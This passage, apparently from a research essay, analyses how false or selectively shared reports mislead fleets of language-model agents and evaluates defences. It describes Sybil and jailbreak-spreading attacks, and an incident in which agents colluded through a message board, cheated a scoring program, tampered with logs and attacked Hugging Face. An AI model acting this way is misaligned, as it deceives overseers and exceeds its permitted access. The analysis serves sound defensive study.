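Most of that drop came from the inversion itself, because inverting four of five stag choices makes the hunt fail whatever the agents believe. If the agents' original choices were counted instead, groups with four inverted agents would have succeeded 77.8% of the time. Only the fall from 97.2% to 77.8% could reflect false reports changing agents' minds.

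Other results suggest that the agents responded to what they read. As the visible share of stag choices went from none to all, an agent's probability of choosing stag rose by about 50 percentage points. Predicting stag whenever the visible share was above the break-even point matched 83% of the choices. For six of the seven models, choices generally moved with the break-even point. An agent that reads four announcements of hare and then chooses hare is acting sensibly, so these agents had not broken any rule.

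The result is fairly weak evidence, though, that shared false beliefs can produce harmful joint action. Most groups would still have coordinated after the program had falsified four reports out of five. Agents were prompted to consider whether they trusted the others, which probably made them more cautious about reports than agents in an ordinary fleet would be, and no game lasted more than four rounds. The main setting also had no runs without inversion for comparison. A cleaner experiment, which the researchers leave to future work, would falsify the record but carry out each agent's real choice.

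### Systemic traps

Franklin and colleagues use the term "systemic traps" for attacks that exploit the collective behavior of many agents, and they describe five kinds. Researchers have demonstrated some component of each, but the idea that one could make a large fleet of language-model agents do harm is mostly conjecture.

| Trap | What researchers have shown | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
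| Congestion: a signal sends many agents after the same limited resource | Simple learning programs overcrowd a good resource | A false headline makes financial agents sell together |
| Interdependence cascade: agents react to one another's reactions | Trading programs amplified the 2010 "Flash Crash"; one planted image spread rule-breaking through a simulated population of AI agents | One fabricated financial report sets off such a crash among agents |
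| Tacit collusion: a shared signal aligns agents against the public interest | Pricing programs learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages | An attacker plants the signal that aligns them |
| Compositional fragments: harmless-looking pieces form a hidden command when agents combine them | Several scattered keys can together trigger a hidden behaviour in one model | The same happens with the pieces spread across many agents |
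| Sybil attack: one party poses as many | Simulated sham agents pull a debate towards a wrong answer | Sham agents distort large reputation or governance systems |

Only some of these involve a shared false belief. Compositional fragments combine into a hidden command, so an agent that obeys it is compromised. The signal behind tacit collusion needn't be false. Congestion traps and cascades fit the water network best, though most of the evidence for them comes from simpler programs. Franklin and colleagues cite one experiment with AI agents, in which Gu and colleagues (2024) planted an adversarial image in one agent's memory. The image spread as agents interacted in pairs, until almost all agents in a large simulated population were jailbroken, meaning they ignored their safety rules. That attack compromised the agents rather than giving them a false belief.

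The Flash Crash shows the limits of the evidence from simpler programs. One large automated sell order led high-frequency trading programs to pass the same contracts rapidly among themselves. Buyers withdrew, and prices fell faster than people could react. Programs responding to one another can therefore turn a single event into a crash, but the order was real, so this crash didn't depend on a false belief. The 2013 tweet was false, but there is no clear evidence of how much automated trading contributed to the fall in prices that followed. Neither event alone demonstrates the whole sequence that Franklin and colleagues describe.

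The evidence for Sybil attacks is more direct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites experiments by Cui and Du in which a minority of agents controlled by an attacker argued confidently in a debate and led the other agents to a conclusion the attacker had chosen. The result therefore depends on having dishonest members in the group. The same report mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. This doesn't prove that anyone was deceived, but an agent that counted each account as an independent voice would greatly overestimate the number of independent voices.

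Franklin has made a stronger claim about the evidence than the paper does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes him as writing on X that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", while the paper calls systemic traps a more theoretical attack surface. These statements can both be true if a small debate with sham agents, or a jailbreak spreading through simulated ones, counts as a proof of concept. Neither experiment shows that false reports could steer a working fleet of hundreds of agents.

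### Coordination without a deceiver

In the largest known case of agents doing harm together in 2026, no outsider deceived the agents. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of them to work independently on a very difficult test of hacking skill. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised themselves into a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

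For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model behind the incident was an internal research prototype never intended for release.

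The agents in this incident broke the rules of the test, and many knew enough about what they were doing to try to hide it. They were not compliant agents acting on a false belief, so the incident doesn't support the claim that deceiving a fleet can make it do harm. It does weaken an assumption in the correlation arithmetic, because the agents were supposed to be separate, each in its own sandbox. An operator who calculated the risk of joint failure as if they were independent would have underestimated it by an enormous factor.

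It remains unresolved how the agents first found the board. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, suggest a hidden channel between the runs, but allow that the agents may have had common inputs or discovered the board independently. They checked public test software for hidden channels. In the default set-up of one tool, mini-SWE-agent, two containers that were supposed to be separate could pass messages over a shared network. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped the messages, and the container could still do its own work.

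Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent receives another agent's unsafe work. They built 20 scenarios, inserted a fragment of half-finished harmful work into an agent's history and told it to continue. On normal tasks, agents in the four set-ups they tested took harmful actions 0% to 5% of the time. After the insertion, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful act directly. An agent can therefore seem safe when tested alone and still be likely to continue harm that another agent has started. However, the inserted fragments contained a prohibited plan, not just a false fact, so they test an agent's obedience to its rules more than its beliefs. The experiments also didn't show the behaviour spreading from agent to agent unaided.

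OpenAI had already tried to stop the coordination once. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents caused an outage in early July by overloading an internal software repository, which led OpenAI to investigate. By July 6, OpenAI had cleared the message board and fixed the flaw the agents were exploiting, and it believed the problem was over. The coordination that Greenblatt describes took place from July 7 to July 13. Those agents wanted the board for their own purposes. Compliant agents would have no such reason to restore a false report that their operator had deleted, but they could still do so by reposting what they remembered.

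## Defences that change who hears what

Deleting a false report achieves little if agents repost it from memory, so an operator might do better to decide in advance who hears from whom. Results in network epistemology seem to conflict on how to do this. Zollman found that honest inquirers were more often right when they had few links. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added a biased source, and in that case dense links work best, according to Weatherall and colleagues.

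### One leaking test pump

Holman and Bruner add to Zollman's model one agent whose results always lean the same way. Weatherall and colleagues explain that this agent draws from a biased arm, so its trials of B succeed at a different rate from everyone else's. It shares its results with the other inquirers, whereas the propagandist in selective sharing runs no trials and never addresses the scientists. Holman and Bruner conclude that one such agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth.

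An outsider could turn one of the water network's twenty testing agents into a biased agent by damaging the pump it uses, without altering any software. Suppose B then holds pressure in only 40% of trials on that pump. The agent reports exactly what it measures, so it is still compliant.

Dense links between the testing agents dilute the biased results from the leaking pump. If the agents share results in a cycle, an agent next to the leaking pump sees only its own results, those of one sound neighbour and those from the leaking pump. On average, B succeeds in (55 + 55 + 40) ÷ 3 = 50% of these trials, so it looks no better than A. In a complete network, every agent sees all twenty sets of results, and B succeeds in 54.25% of trials on average. More rounds will never raise that figure to 55%, but it is high enough to keep the group on B.

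One of Holman and Bruner's two remedies lets the agents form the network themselves by choosing whom to trust. Weatherall and colleagues describe scientists who can ignore results that would be very unlikely if their own current beliefs were true. This works better when each report covers more trials:

| Trials per report | Average successes on the leaking pump | Chance of a result at least this bad if B's rate is 55% |
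|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 26% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 80 | 0.001% |

An agent that ignored anything with less than a 1% chance would accept the ten-trial report and reject the other two.

The same rule can protect a false belief. An agent convinced that B's rate is 45% would accept the leaking pump's 80 successes in 200 but reject an average honest report of 110, because a result that good would have only a 0.3% chance if the rate were 45%. Large samples therefore help only agents that start out roughly correct.

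The operator can avoid this problem by comparing the testing agents with one another instead of with anyone's beliefs. The log records which agent ran each trial, so the operator can add up each agent's ten-trial reports. After twenty rounds, the leaking pump would show about 80 successes in 200 trials, and the chance that any of twenty sound pumps would do so badly is about 0.03%. The operator would still need to investigate a low score, because B might really work badly in that district.

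### Which links to add and which to cut

The models disagree about links because they deal with different threats.

| Threat | Links that help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck among honest inquirers who choose what to test | Few links among the inquirers | Some of them go on testing B |
| A biased source among the inquirers | Many links among the inquirers | Sound results dilute the biased ones |
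| A propagandist who addresses only the readers | Many links from inquirers to readers | Readers see the results that the propagandist leaves out |
| Pressure to agree with stated opinions | Few links that carry only opinions | Agents are more likely to say what they think |

The last row is based on a model by Mohseni and Williams. Weatherall and O'Connor report that agents in that model stated their real views more often in a cycle, and that opinions were particularly uninformative in a star, where everyone is linked to one central agent. The experiments with committed agents gave less consistent results for language models.

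The water network can follow both recommendations by treating evidence and opinions differently. Its testing agents try B whatever they believe, so the network has no reason to hide results from them. The acting agents should receive results from all twenty testing agents, but they don't need to see one another's pump settings, which add no further evidence about B.

Little evidence suggests that sparse links generally help groups of language models. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) compared five network structures with the same agents, tasks and starting answers. Fully connected and hierarchical groups gained the most accuracy, while rings and sparse networks improved more gradually. However, a hierarchy depends heavily on its central agents. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false content spread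 faster and further from central agents than from those at the edges.

Changing the links between agents may also fail to block the route a falsehood takes. In the experiments with invented products, Yu and colleagues compared a fully connected group, a tree and a pair of linked communities. False claims spread widely in all three, and splitting the agents into two communities didn't slow the spread. Among the Qwen models, a claim gained its last new believers after an average of 3.7 rounds in the two communities and 5.1 in the fully connected group. All the agents searched the same web, so they were connected through it even when they could exchange few messages.

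### Removing duplicates

An acting agent facing selective sharing needs to read 16 of the twenty reports directly, partly because it counts some unlucky reports twice. To see how much duplicates matter, suppose the agent reads k reports chosen at random. If it counts duplicates, its log-odds change each round by an average of

0.20k − 3.18

An agent that recognises duplicates has already counted, on average, a share k/20 of the unlucky reports that the propagandist sends. Only the rest can lower its credence, so the change becomes

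0.20k − 3.18 × (1 − k/20) = 0.36k − 3.18

This is positive once k exceeds 8.8, so nine reports are enough.

| Reports read directly | Change per round, duplicates counted | Change per round, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.57 | −2.10 |
| 9 | −1.37 | +0.06 |
| 16 | +0.03 | +2.58 |
| 20 | +0.84 | +4.01 |

If duplicates are removed, an agent that reads everything becomes immune, since the propagandist can send it only reports it already has. But an agent that reads three reports is hardly better off, and would still go from a credence of 0.98 to preferring A after two average rounds. Removing duplicates therefore helps mainly when agents read widely, as in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations.

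A fleet can avoid double-counting evidence more reliably than a scientific community can. Its logging software can number each batch of trials when the batch ends, and discard any later report with the same number before an agent reads it. Scientists often come across the same study again in reviews and press coverage, and have to spot the repetition themselves.

Deleting extra copies of a document probably does little harm to accuracy. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small open models 1,900 questions about fictional events, so that the answers could come only from the documents provided. Extra copies of a document, exact or paraphrased, did not significantly improve accuracy. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, raised accuracy by 17% to 47%.

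### Copies with different words

Software that looks for identical text will miss a paraphrase, and paraphrases can be more persuasive than exact copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could also answer that it was unsure, accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports from different outlets. The model had some reason to respond this way, since different wording from different outlets is some evidence of independent reporting, but an attacker can easily produce such reports.

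Telling a model that the reports share a source helps only if the model uses the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, whether the information came as a note or a table. Two locally run models ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

An operator might go further and tell agents to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the effect of this instruction. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each sent three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time. They varied how closely related the errors in one source's reports were, from unrelated to identical.

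The prompt described the whole process, so each problem had an exact correct probability. When errors were unrelated, three agreeing reports from one source were worth as much as three independent reports. They were worth 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports at two intermediate settings, and one when they were pure copies, so counting each source once is correct only for pure copies.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities without the instruction. When given it, both followed it almost perfectly, which raised their mean squared error from almost zero to 0.044 when the errors were unrelated, a typical error of 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna reasoned less well without the instruction and followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 problems, but its answers improved slightly with it. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were unrelated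 and more accurate when the reports were copies.

In the water network, the instruction would do serious damage if "source" meant the testing agent, because each agent's second batch is new evidence. An acting agent that kept only the first report from each of the twenty testing agents would learn nothing about B after the first round. Software should remove only duplicate reports, identified by batch number. Shao and colleagues also show that the strongest models can weigh related reports correctly when told exactly how the reports are related, but a fleet's operator will rarely have that information for free text.

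### Following a claim through many hands

A batch number is a simple form of provenance, the record of which observation a claim came from and who passed it on. It helps little if agents drop it when they summarise. The DelibTrace groups lost many critical facts in discussion, and agents can lose a claim's source in the same way.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a provenance record survives. They passed claims through five small open models in turn, each of which wrote a summary for the next. With plain text, 31% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. When each claim came with a structured record of its source, evidence, support status and history, 96% did. In chains that used one model throughout, the figures were 63% with plain text and 97% with the record.

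Part of this improvement may have come from the structured format, which gave the claim its own field, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. One model, Mistral 7B, returned a complete record only 65% of the time. A fleet can avoid that loss by having ordinary software attach the record, so no language model has to copy it.

The record can preserve the meaning of a false claim as well as a true one. All of Cao and Dou's claims lacked adequate evidence, and the record helped keep their meaning intact as they were passed on. It would do the same for a planted pump report. Once the operator identified the report as false, the record would help them find the ten summaries derived from that report.

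Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, proposes rules for deciding how much to trust a claim based on the record of who passed it on. The rules come from the study of hadith, the reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds, whose scholars graded every person in the chain that passed a report on. Under Raja's rules, a chain gets the grade of its weakest transmitter, and a claim with a transmitter missing from its chain can get only a low grade. A second chain can raise the grade only if it is independent, so it can't share a transmitter, a family of models or an original source with the first.

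In the water network, the rule about shared models applies to conclusions drawn from repair logs but not to the results of pump trials. If a hundred copies of one model read a log and conclude that B caused a leak, they may all have misread it in the same way, so their agreement adds little evidence. Twenty agents testing pumps can run on one model and still provide independent evidence, because the results depend on chance and the pumps.

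Raja tested the scheme on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks after deliberately corrupting some of them. The scheme blocked all 4,057 statements that had passed through a step with a failing grade. But the step with the highest error rate, 18%, never received a grade because it handled too few statements in the sample used for grading. An attacker who planted reports rarely, through a little-used channel, might escape notice in the same way. The scheme also released at most 4.8% of the statements, mainly because its content check was inconclusive for most ordinary prose. At that rate, an acting agent would receive about one of its twenty reports.

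Attackers can also forge provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, found no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain, and the systems it reviewed did not establish that their records would reveal tampering. Even an accurate record of where a claim came from can't show that the source lied. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, the added observers at one point went back to the original testimonies instead of relying on others' interpretations. This made them cautious but didn't help the group find the object, because the false witness was one of the original sources.

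### Pooling small batches

Pooling results into a single report leaves a propagandist with fewer unlucky reports to pass on. If the water network combined each round's twenty batches into one report of 200 trials, that report would contain more failures than successes in only about 7% of rounds. The average downward pull would fall from 3.18 to about 0.10 a round, while an agent that read every pooled report would still gain 4.01.

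Weatherall and colleagues tested a similar change. They gave a community 100 trials a round and varied how many scientists shared them, from a few who ran large studies to many who ran small ones. The policy makers reached accurate beliefs under every arrangement when there was no propagandist, but when there was one, their beliefs became less accurate as the studies got smaller. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that scientists should combine small studies before publishing, so that nobody can pick out a misleading one.

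Pooling gives less protection to agents that depend entirely on the outsider for information, because the outsider could hide every favourable pool and pass on the rest. But an unfavourable pool would occur only about once in 15 rounds, and overturning a credence of 0.98 would take about three of them. The outsider would therefore need roughly 44 rounds, compared with two when choosing among separate batches.

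Pooling creates a single point of failure. A forged batch of three successes in ten lowers one agent's log-odds by 0.80, while a forged pool of 90 successes in 200 lowers them by 4.01 for every agent that reads it. The forged pool is easier to spot, because an honest pool would have 90 or fewer successes only about once in 360 rounds, whereas one honest batch in ten has three or fewer. A forged pool no more unusual than the forged batch would show about 100 successes in 200 and have almost no effect. An attacker who wanted to stay inconspicuous would therefore gain little from forging one pool, but could do a lot of harm by controlling the program that calculates every pool.

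A fleet's operator can limit this risk by having several separate programs add up the same log and raising an alarm if their totals differ. These should be ordinary programs, since a language model asked to summarise twenty reports might leave some out, and several copies of it might leave out the same ones. This check fails if the attacker alters the log, because the totals will all be wrong in the same way. The operator should also keep each batch's results separate, because a combined figure would hide a leaking test pump or a district where B really does fail.

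### Reporting everything, or a random sample

Selective sharing depends on someone choosing which reports the agents see. In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations of journalists, policy makers who relied on a journalist who reported every result ended up with very accurate beliefs.

Medicine has tried to make reporting more complete through trial registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, so that others can see if a result never appears. Some evidence suggests that this changes what gets published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart and lung trials funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 after registration began. Other things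 changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that researchers report its results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 41% of trials covered by a US reporting law met its one-year deadline. A fleet can do much better, because software can create an entry when a test begins and add the result when it ends, without anyone deciding whether the result is worth reporting. Numbering the entries would let an acting agent see if it had received only five of twenty entries.

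Registration would also defeat biased production. An outsider who ran fifty single trials of B and published only the failures would lower an agent's log-odds by about 4.5. If the fleet accepted only registered trials and demanded every result, the same fifty trials would raise the log-odds by about 1.0 on average, since most would be successes. Anyone planting a report would have to forge its registration as well as its result.

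If agents can't read everything, a random sample is the next best choice, provided the outsider can't influence which reports are drawn. The margin for error is small. If a search tool were 2.3 times as likely to return an unlucky report as any other, an acting agent would on average learn nothing about B from its results, and a stronger bias would make the agent think worse of B.

With random samples, different agents see different reports, so an unlucky round is less likely to turn the whole fleet against B at once. However, the agents learn more slowly as a result.

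Complete reporting fails if the agents receive every report but don't read them all, as happened in most of the runs that tested agents for overclaiming. Copies of one model may also stop reading at the same point. Suppose every acting agent reads the first twelve of twenty reports, and an outsider who controls the order puts the unlucky ones first. The agents would then gain about 0.12 a round, instead of 2.41 from twelve random reports. Giving them the total for all twenty would prevent this, because the total doesn't depend on the order of the reports.

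## Defences that change how agents weigh reports

An operator can't always guarantee that every report reaches every agent. An acting agent that has received only five unlucky reports may still be able to protect itself by drawing conclusions from the fact that the other fifteen are missing.

### Reading silence as evidence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples and knows how many each box contains. Buyers know only that a box holds between zero and 100. The seller may leave the label blank or vague but can't lie on it, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude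 that a box with a blank label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and does best to state the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds a fixed number of facts about a product and may hide any of them. Buyers assume that any fact he hides is unfavourable, so hiding it doesn't help.

The outsider in the water network is promoting setting A, so it withholds the reports that favour B. An acting agent as suspicious as Grossman's buyers would assume that every missing report showed ten successes out of ten, so the outsider would lose by withholding any.

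An agent that knows the outsider's rule can be less extreme. Suppose it knows that twenty reports exist and that the outsider passes on only those with more failures than successes. Each report then goes missing 74% of the time if B is better and 50% of the time if B is worse. Each missing report therefore multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.49, which adds 0.40 to the log-odds, about as much as two surplus successes.

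| Evidence | Change in log-odds for B |
|---|---|
| Five reports of four successes in ten | −2.01 |
| Fifteen missing reports | +5.98 |
| Total | +3.97 |

An undecided agent that makes this inference ends at a credence of 0.98, compared with 0.12 for one that ignores the missing reports. With this inference, the outsider's selection would raise the agent's log-odds by about 2.7 in an average round instead of lowering them by 3.18.

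### What the inference requires

The agent has to know roughly how many reports the outsider could have shown. In this example, it favours B only if it believes at least six reports are missing. An agent that thought only five tests had taken place would end at 0.12. Milgrom's result likewise assumes that buyers can detect any withholding, and he leaves open the case where they don't know how many facts the salesman has. A numbered log would let the acting agents count the reports.

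The agents also have to know that someone chose the reports, and which way that person leaned. If a failed server had lost fifteen reports at random, the gaps would not be evidence about B, and 0.12 would be the right credence. Guessing the wrong direction is worse than not guessing. If B were dangerous, an outsider could hide that just by deleting the bad reports, because agents who guessed wrong would count each gap in B's favour. Usman's warning about a biased ranking gave neither the direction of the bias nor the number of missing posts, so even an ideal reader could not have corrected for it precisely.

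Limited attention matters less, because a reader who knows how the reports were selected can allow for it. In another of Milgrom's models, buyers can take in only some of the facts, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones and buyers allow for that. Similarly, if an acting agent can read only five reports, knows that they are the worst five of twenty, and sees four successes in each, it should reach a credence of about 0.95 in B. If B were worse, the worst five reports would usually show far fewer successes.

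Both models rule out lying, so the inference gives no protection against planted reports. It also doesn't always force a sender to reveal everything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that its disclosure game can end in full, partial or no disclosure. The operator would do better to have ordinary software count the gaps and correct for them than to hope that the outsider gives up or that a language model does the calculation.

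### Distrust that splits a group

Few agents will know a sender's rule, so a simpler defence is to give less weight to sources that seem unreliable. One sign of unreliability is disagreement. To an agent that trusts its own judgment, a source that has reached the opposite conclusion seems likely to have poor data or methods.

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) added to Zollman's model the habit of discounting evidence from people who disagree. Its real-world example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each side discounts the other's evidence.

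The model's agents use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for evidence that might not be genuine. With the simplest measure of distrust, the rule comes to this:

credence after = credence before + (1 − m × d) × (change that Bayes' rule would give)

Here d is the difference between the two agents' credences, and m is the strength of distrust. At m = 0, every agent believes every result. At m = 2, an agent gives no weight to anyone whose credence differs from its own by 0.5 or more.

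Suppose two agents have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 that B is better, B succeeds in 60% of trials, and m is 2. The first agent tests B, gets seven successes in ten, and raises its credence to 0.88. Under Bayes' rule, the second agent's credence would rise to 0.68, and it would start testing B. But their credences initially differed by 0.3, so the second agent makes only 40% of that change and reaches 0.45. It still prefers A, and because the gap has grown to 0.43, it will give the first agent's next result even less weight.

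O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents in which everyone saw everyone's results. Without distrust, every group eventually agreed. Across all the settings they tried, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the falsehood, and 50% in a permanent split. They warn against reading too much into these shares, which depend on the chosen settings. A permanent split can occur only when m is above 1, because otherwise every agent has at least a little influence on every other. At m = 1, groups still agreed but took two to three times as long.

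More distrust also left more agents with the false belief. In a harsher version, agents that disagreed strongly enough treated each other's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite, which usually made the group's beliefs even worse.

### Disagreement about several things at once

Agents in a fleet hold beliefs about many things, and may judge one another on all of them. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, gave agents two unrelated questions and measured the distance between agents across both:

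d = √(difference on question 1² + difference on question 2²)

The largest possible distance rises from 1 to 1.41, so a permanent split becomes possible once m exceeds 0.71. The agents also formed factions. Those who agreed on one question listened to each other on the other, so their beliefs on the two questions became correlated even though the questions were unrelated. As m increased, fewer agents reached the truth. The same thing happened with three questions.

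This lets an outsider block good evidence about B without saying anything about B. If m = 0.9 and an acting agent's credence in B is 0.65 lower than a testing agent's, the acting agent still gives the testing agent's results about 40% of their normal weight. If a false report about an unrelated sensor then makes their credences on that question differ by 0.95, the distance between the two agents rises to 1.15 and the weight falls to zero.

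The result depends on how agents combine their disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if agents judged each other by the question they agreed on most, adding questions could increase trust.

### Why general distrust blocks corrections

If a deceived agent discounts reports from agents that disagree with it, it discounts the agents that know the truth and could correct it. Honest reports would normally restore an acting agent's credence in B after it had fallen to 0.02. But if m is 1.1 and the testing agents have credences of 0.98, the acting agent ignores all their reports and never recovers. It still gives full weight to reports from other agents with credences of 0.02.

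An intermediary might help. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group of researchers review the evidence, hoping that each side would trust people whose views are closer to its own. In the model, the deceived agent would give 47% of the normal weight to test results from an agent with a credence of 0.5.

Discounting every report equally can't split the group in this way, but it doesn't protect the group either. If acting agents gave every report half its normal weight, an agent linked to three testing agents would be deceived after four rounds instead of two, and correcting it would also take twice as long.

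Language models may form lasting preferences about whom to trust even without such a rule. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to hand a task to in each of 50 rounds. In most runs, they settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, and it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm that tries both options before settling usually found the better peer. An outsider who made a good source look bad for a few rounds might therefore not need to do so again.

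All of this assumes that everyone is honest. O'Connor and Weatherall stress that distrust is valuable when some sources are biased, as in Holman and Bruner's model. They suggest a different test: distrust a source if its evidence persistently differs from that of most other sources. The water network's operator could find the leaking test pump this way.

### Dropping extreme reports

Computer scientists have long studied a related problem, Byzantine fault tolerance, in which a group must agree on a decision even though some members may send false messages or tell different members different things. In the classic setting, the honest members can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group is faulty, so a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones.

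An example with three members shows why. The second member tells the first that B held pressure, but the third says the second told it that B had failed. Either the second or the third is lying, and the first can't tell which. A group of 20 testing agents could tolerate six faulty members, and a group of 100 acting agents could tolerate 33.

Agents can agree on a wrong decision, so a fleet also needs a safe way to combine numbers. One common method drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose an outsider forges some of the twenty pump reports to show no successes, and the operator drops as many reports from each end as there are forgeries. The table gives the average number of successes per ten trials, and the agents keep running B if that average is above five.

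| Forged reports out of twenty | Average of all reports | Average after dropping extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.23 | 5.35 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 4.40 | 4.88 |

Dropping extremes protects the network against three forgeries, compared with one for a plain average, but an agreement protocol can tolerate six faulty members. Each time the network drops a forgery from the bottom, it also drops an honest report from the top, and losing four honest reports erases B's small advantage. Forged reports of three successes in ten would be harder to filter out, since they look like ordinary bad luck.

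### When no member looks faulty

Both methods rely on the faulty reports being a minority that differs from the rest. If all hundred acting agents have read the same planted report, their conclusions agree and there are no extremes to drop. If one agent had missed the report and still preferred B, the filter would remove its answer as an outlier, even though it was the only correct one. An agreement protocol wouldn't help either. Every agent has followed it honestly, so none counts as faulty, and honest agents that start with the same false belief will agree on it.

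Selective sharing also fails to trigger the filter, in this case because each report is genuine. Suppose an acting agent reads three reports directly, with seven, six and four successes, and receives five more from the outsider, with four, four, four, three and three. The eight reports average 4.38 successes. If the agent drops the highest and lowest reports, it discards the seven and one of the threes, and the average falls to 4.17.

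O'Connor and Weatherall's test works better here if the agent applies it to the channel that delivers the reports rather than to the testing agents that wrote them. After two rounds, the outsider will have passed on about ten reports, all with more failures than successes. Even if B were the worse setting, ten unselected reports would all look like that only about one time in a thousand. The agent can therefore tell that someone has selected the reports, whatever it believes about B.

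The outsider could avoid detection by including some favourable reports, but this would weaken the deception. If its five reports a round looked like an ordinary sample from a setting with a 45% success rate, they would lower an agent's log-odds by about 1.0 instead of 3.18. Reading six reports directly, rather than 16, would then be enough for an agent to drift towards the truth. An agent that read only three would still be deceived, but more slowly.

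### Correcting messages between agents

Researchers have built some defences specifically for groups of language models. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) presents ARGUS, which places a correcting agent on the most important links between the other agents.

1. In the first round, it monitors the links that carry the most traffic between different parts of the group, judging by the shape of the network.
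2. It splits each message into sentences and compares doubtful claims with what its own model knows.
3. If it finds a conflict, it rewrites the message with a persuasive correction.
4. It also guesses what the misinformation is meant to achieve, and in the next round moves to links whose messages seem to serve that aim.

The researchers tested ARGUS on MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments. They placed these arguments in one agent's instructions, one agent's tool or a database that all the agents shared. A language model then scored how far the group's final answer served the aim of the misinformation, from 0 to 10. Without an attack, the score was 1.28. The table gives averages over four models from 2024.

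| Defence | False arguments in one agent's instructions | In one agent's tool | In the shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Agents re-check what they read | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| G-Safeguard, which cuts links to suspicious agents | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| ARGUS | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Across the three attacks, ARGUS lowered the score by about 28% and raised the share of tasks that the groups completed from about 71% to 78%. (The paper's introduction gives a 38% reduction in the score, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

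The attack through the shared database is the closest match to a planted report in a fleet, because it changes no agent. The defences also did worst against it. Cutting links to suspicious agents worked well when the falsehood came in through one agent's tool, but had no effect when it came from the database. One would expect this failure from robust aggregation, since no single agent is the source. ARGUS reduced the score by only 20%, to about three times its level without an attack.

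The correcting agent's lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain that weak result. Giving the agent the truth lowered the score for the database attack only from 3.93 to 3.77. A more likely reason is that ARGUS corrects messages between agents, but each agent can read the database directly. An operator might get better results by placing such a check between the database and the agents that read it.

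ARGUS's reliance on what a model already knows would be a serious problem in the water network, though. The paper defines misinformation as content that contradicts this knowledge, and acknowledges that information from outside sources that changes over time would need other defences. No model knows from its training whether B held pressure last night, so ARGUS shares the main weakness of the one-sentence warning that Becker and colleagues tested. It also has nothing to correct when every report is true.

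### Auditing each change of belief

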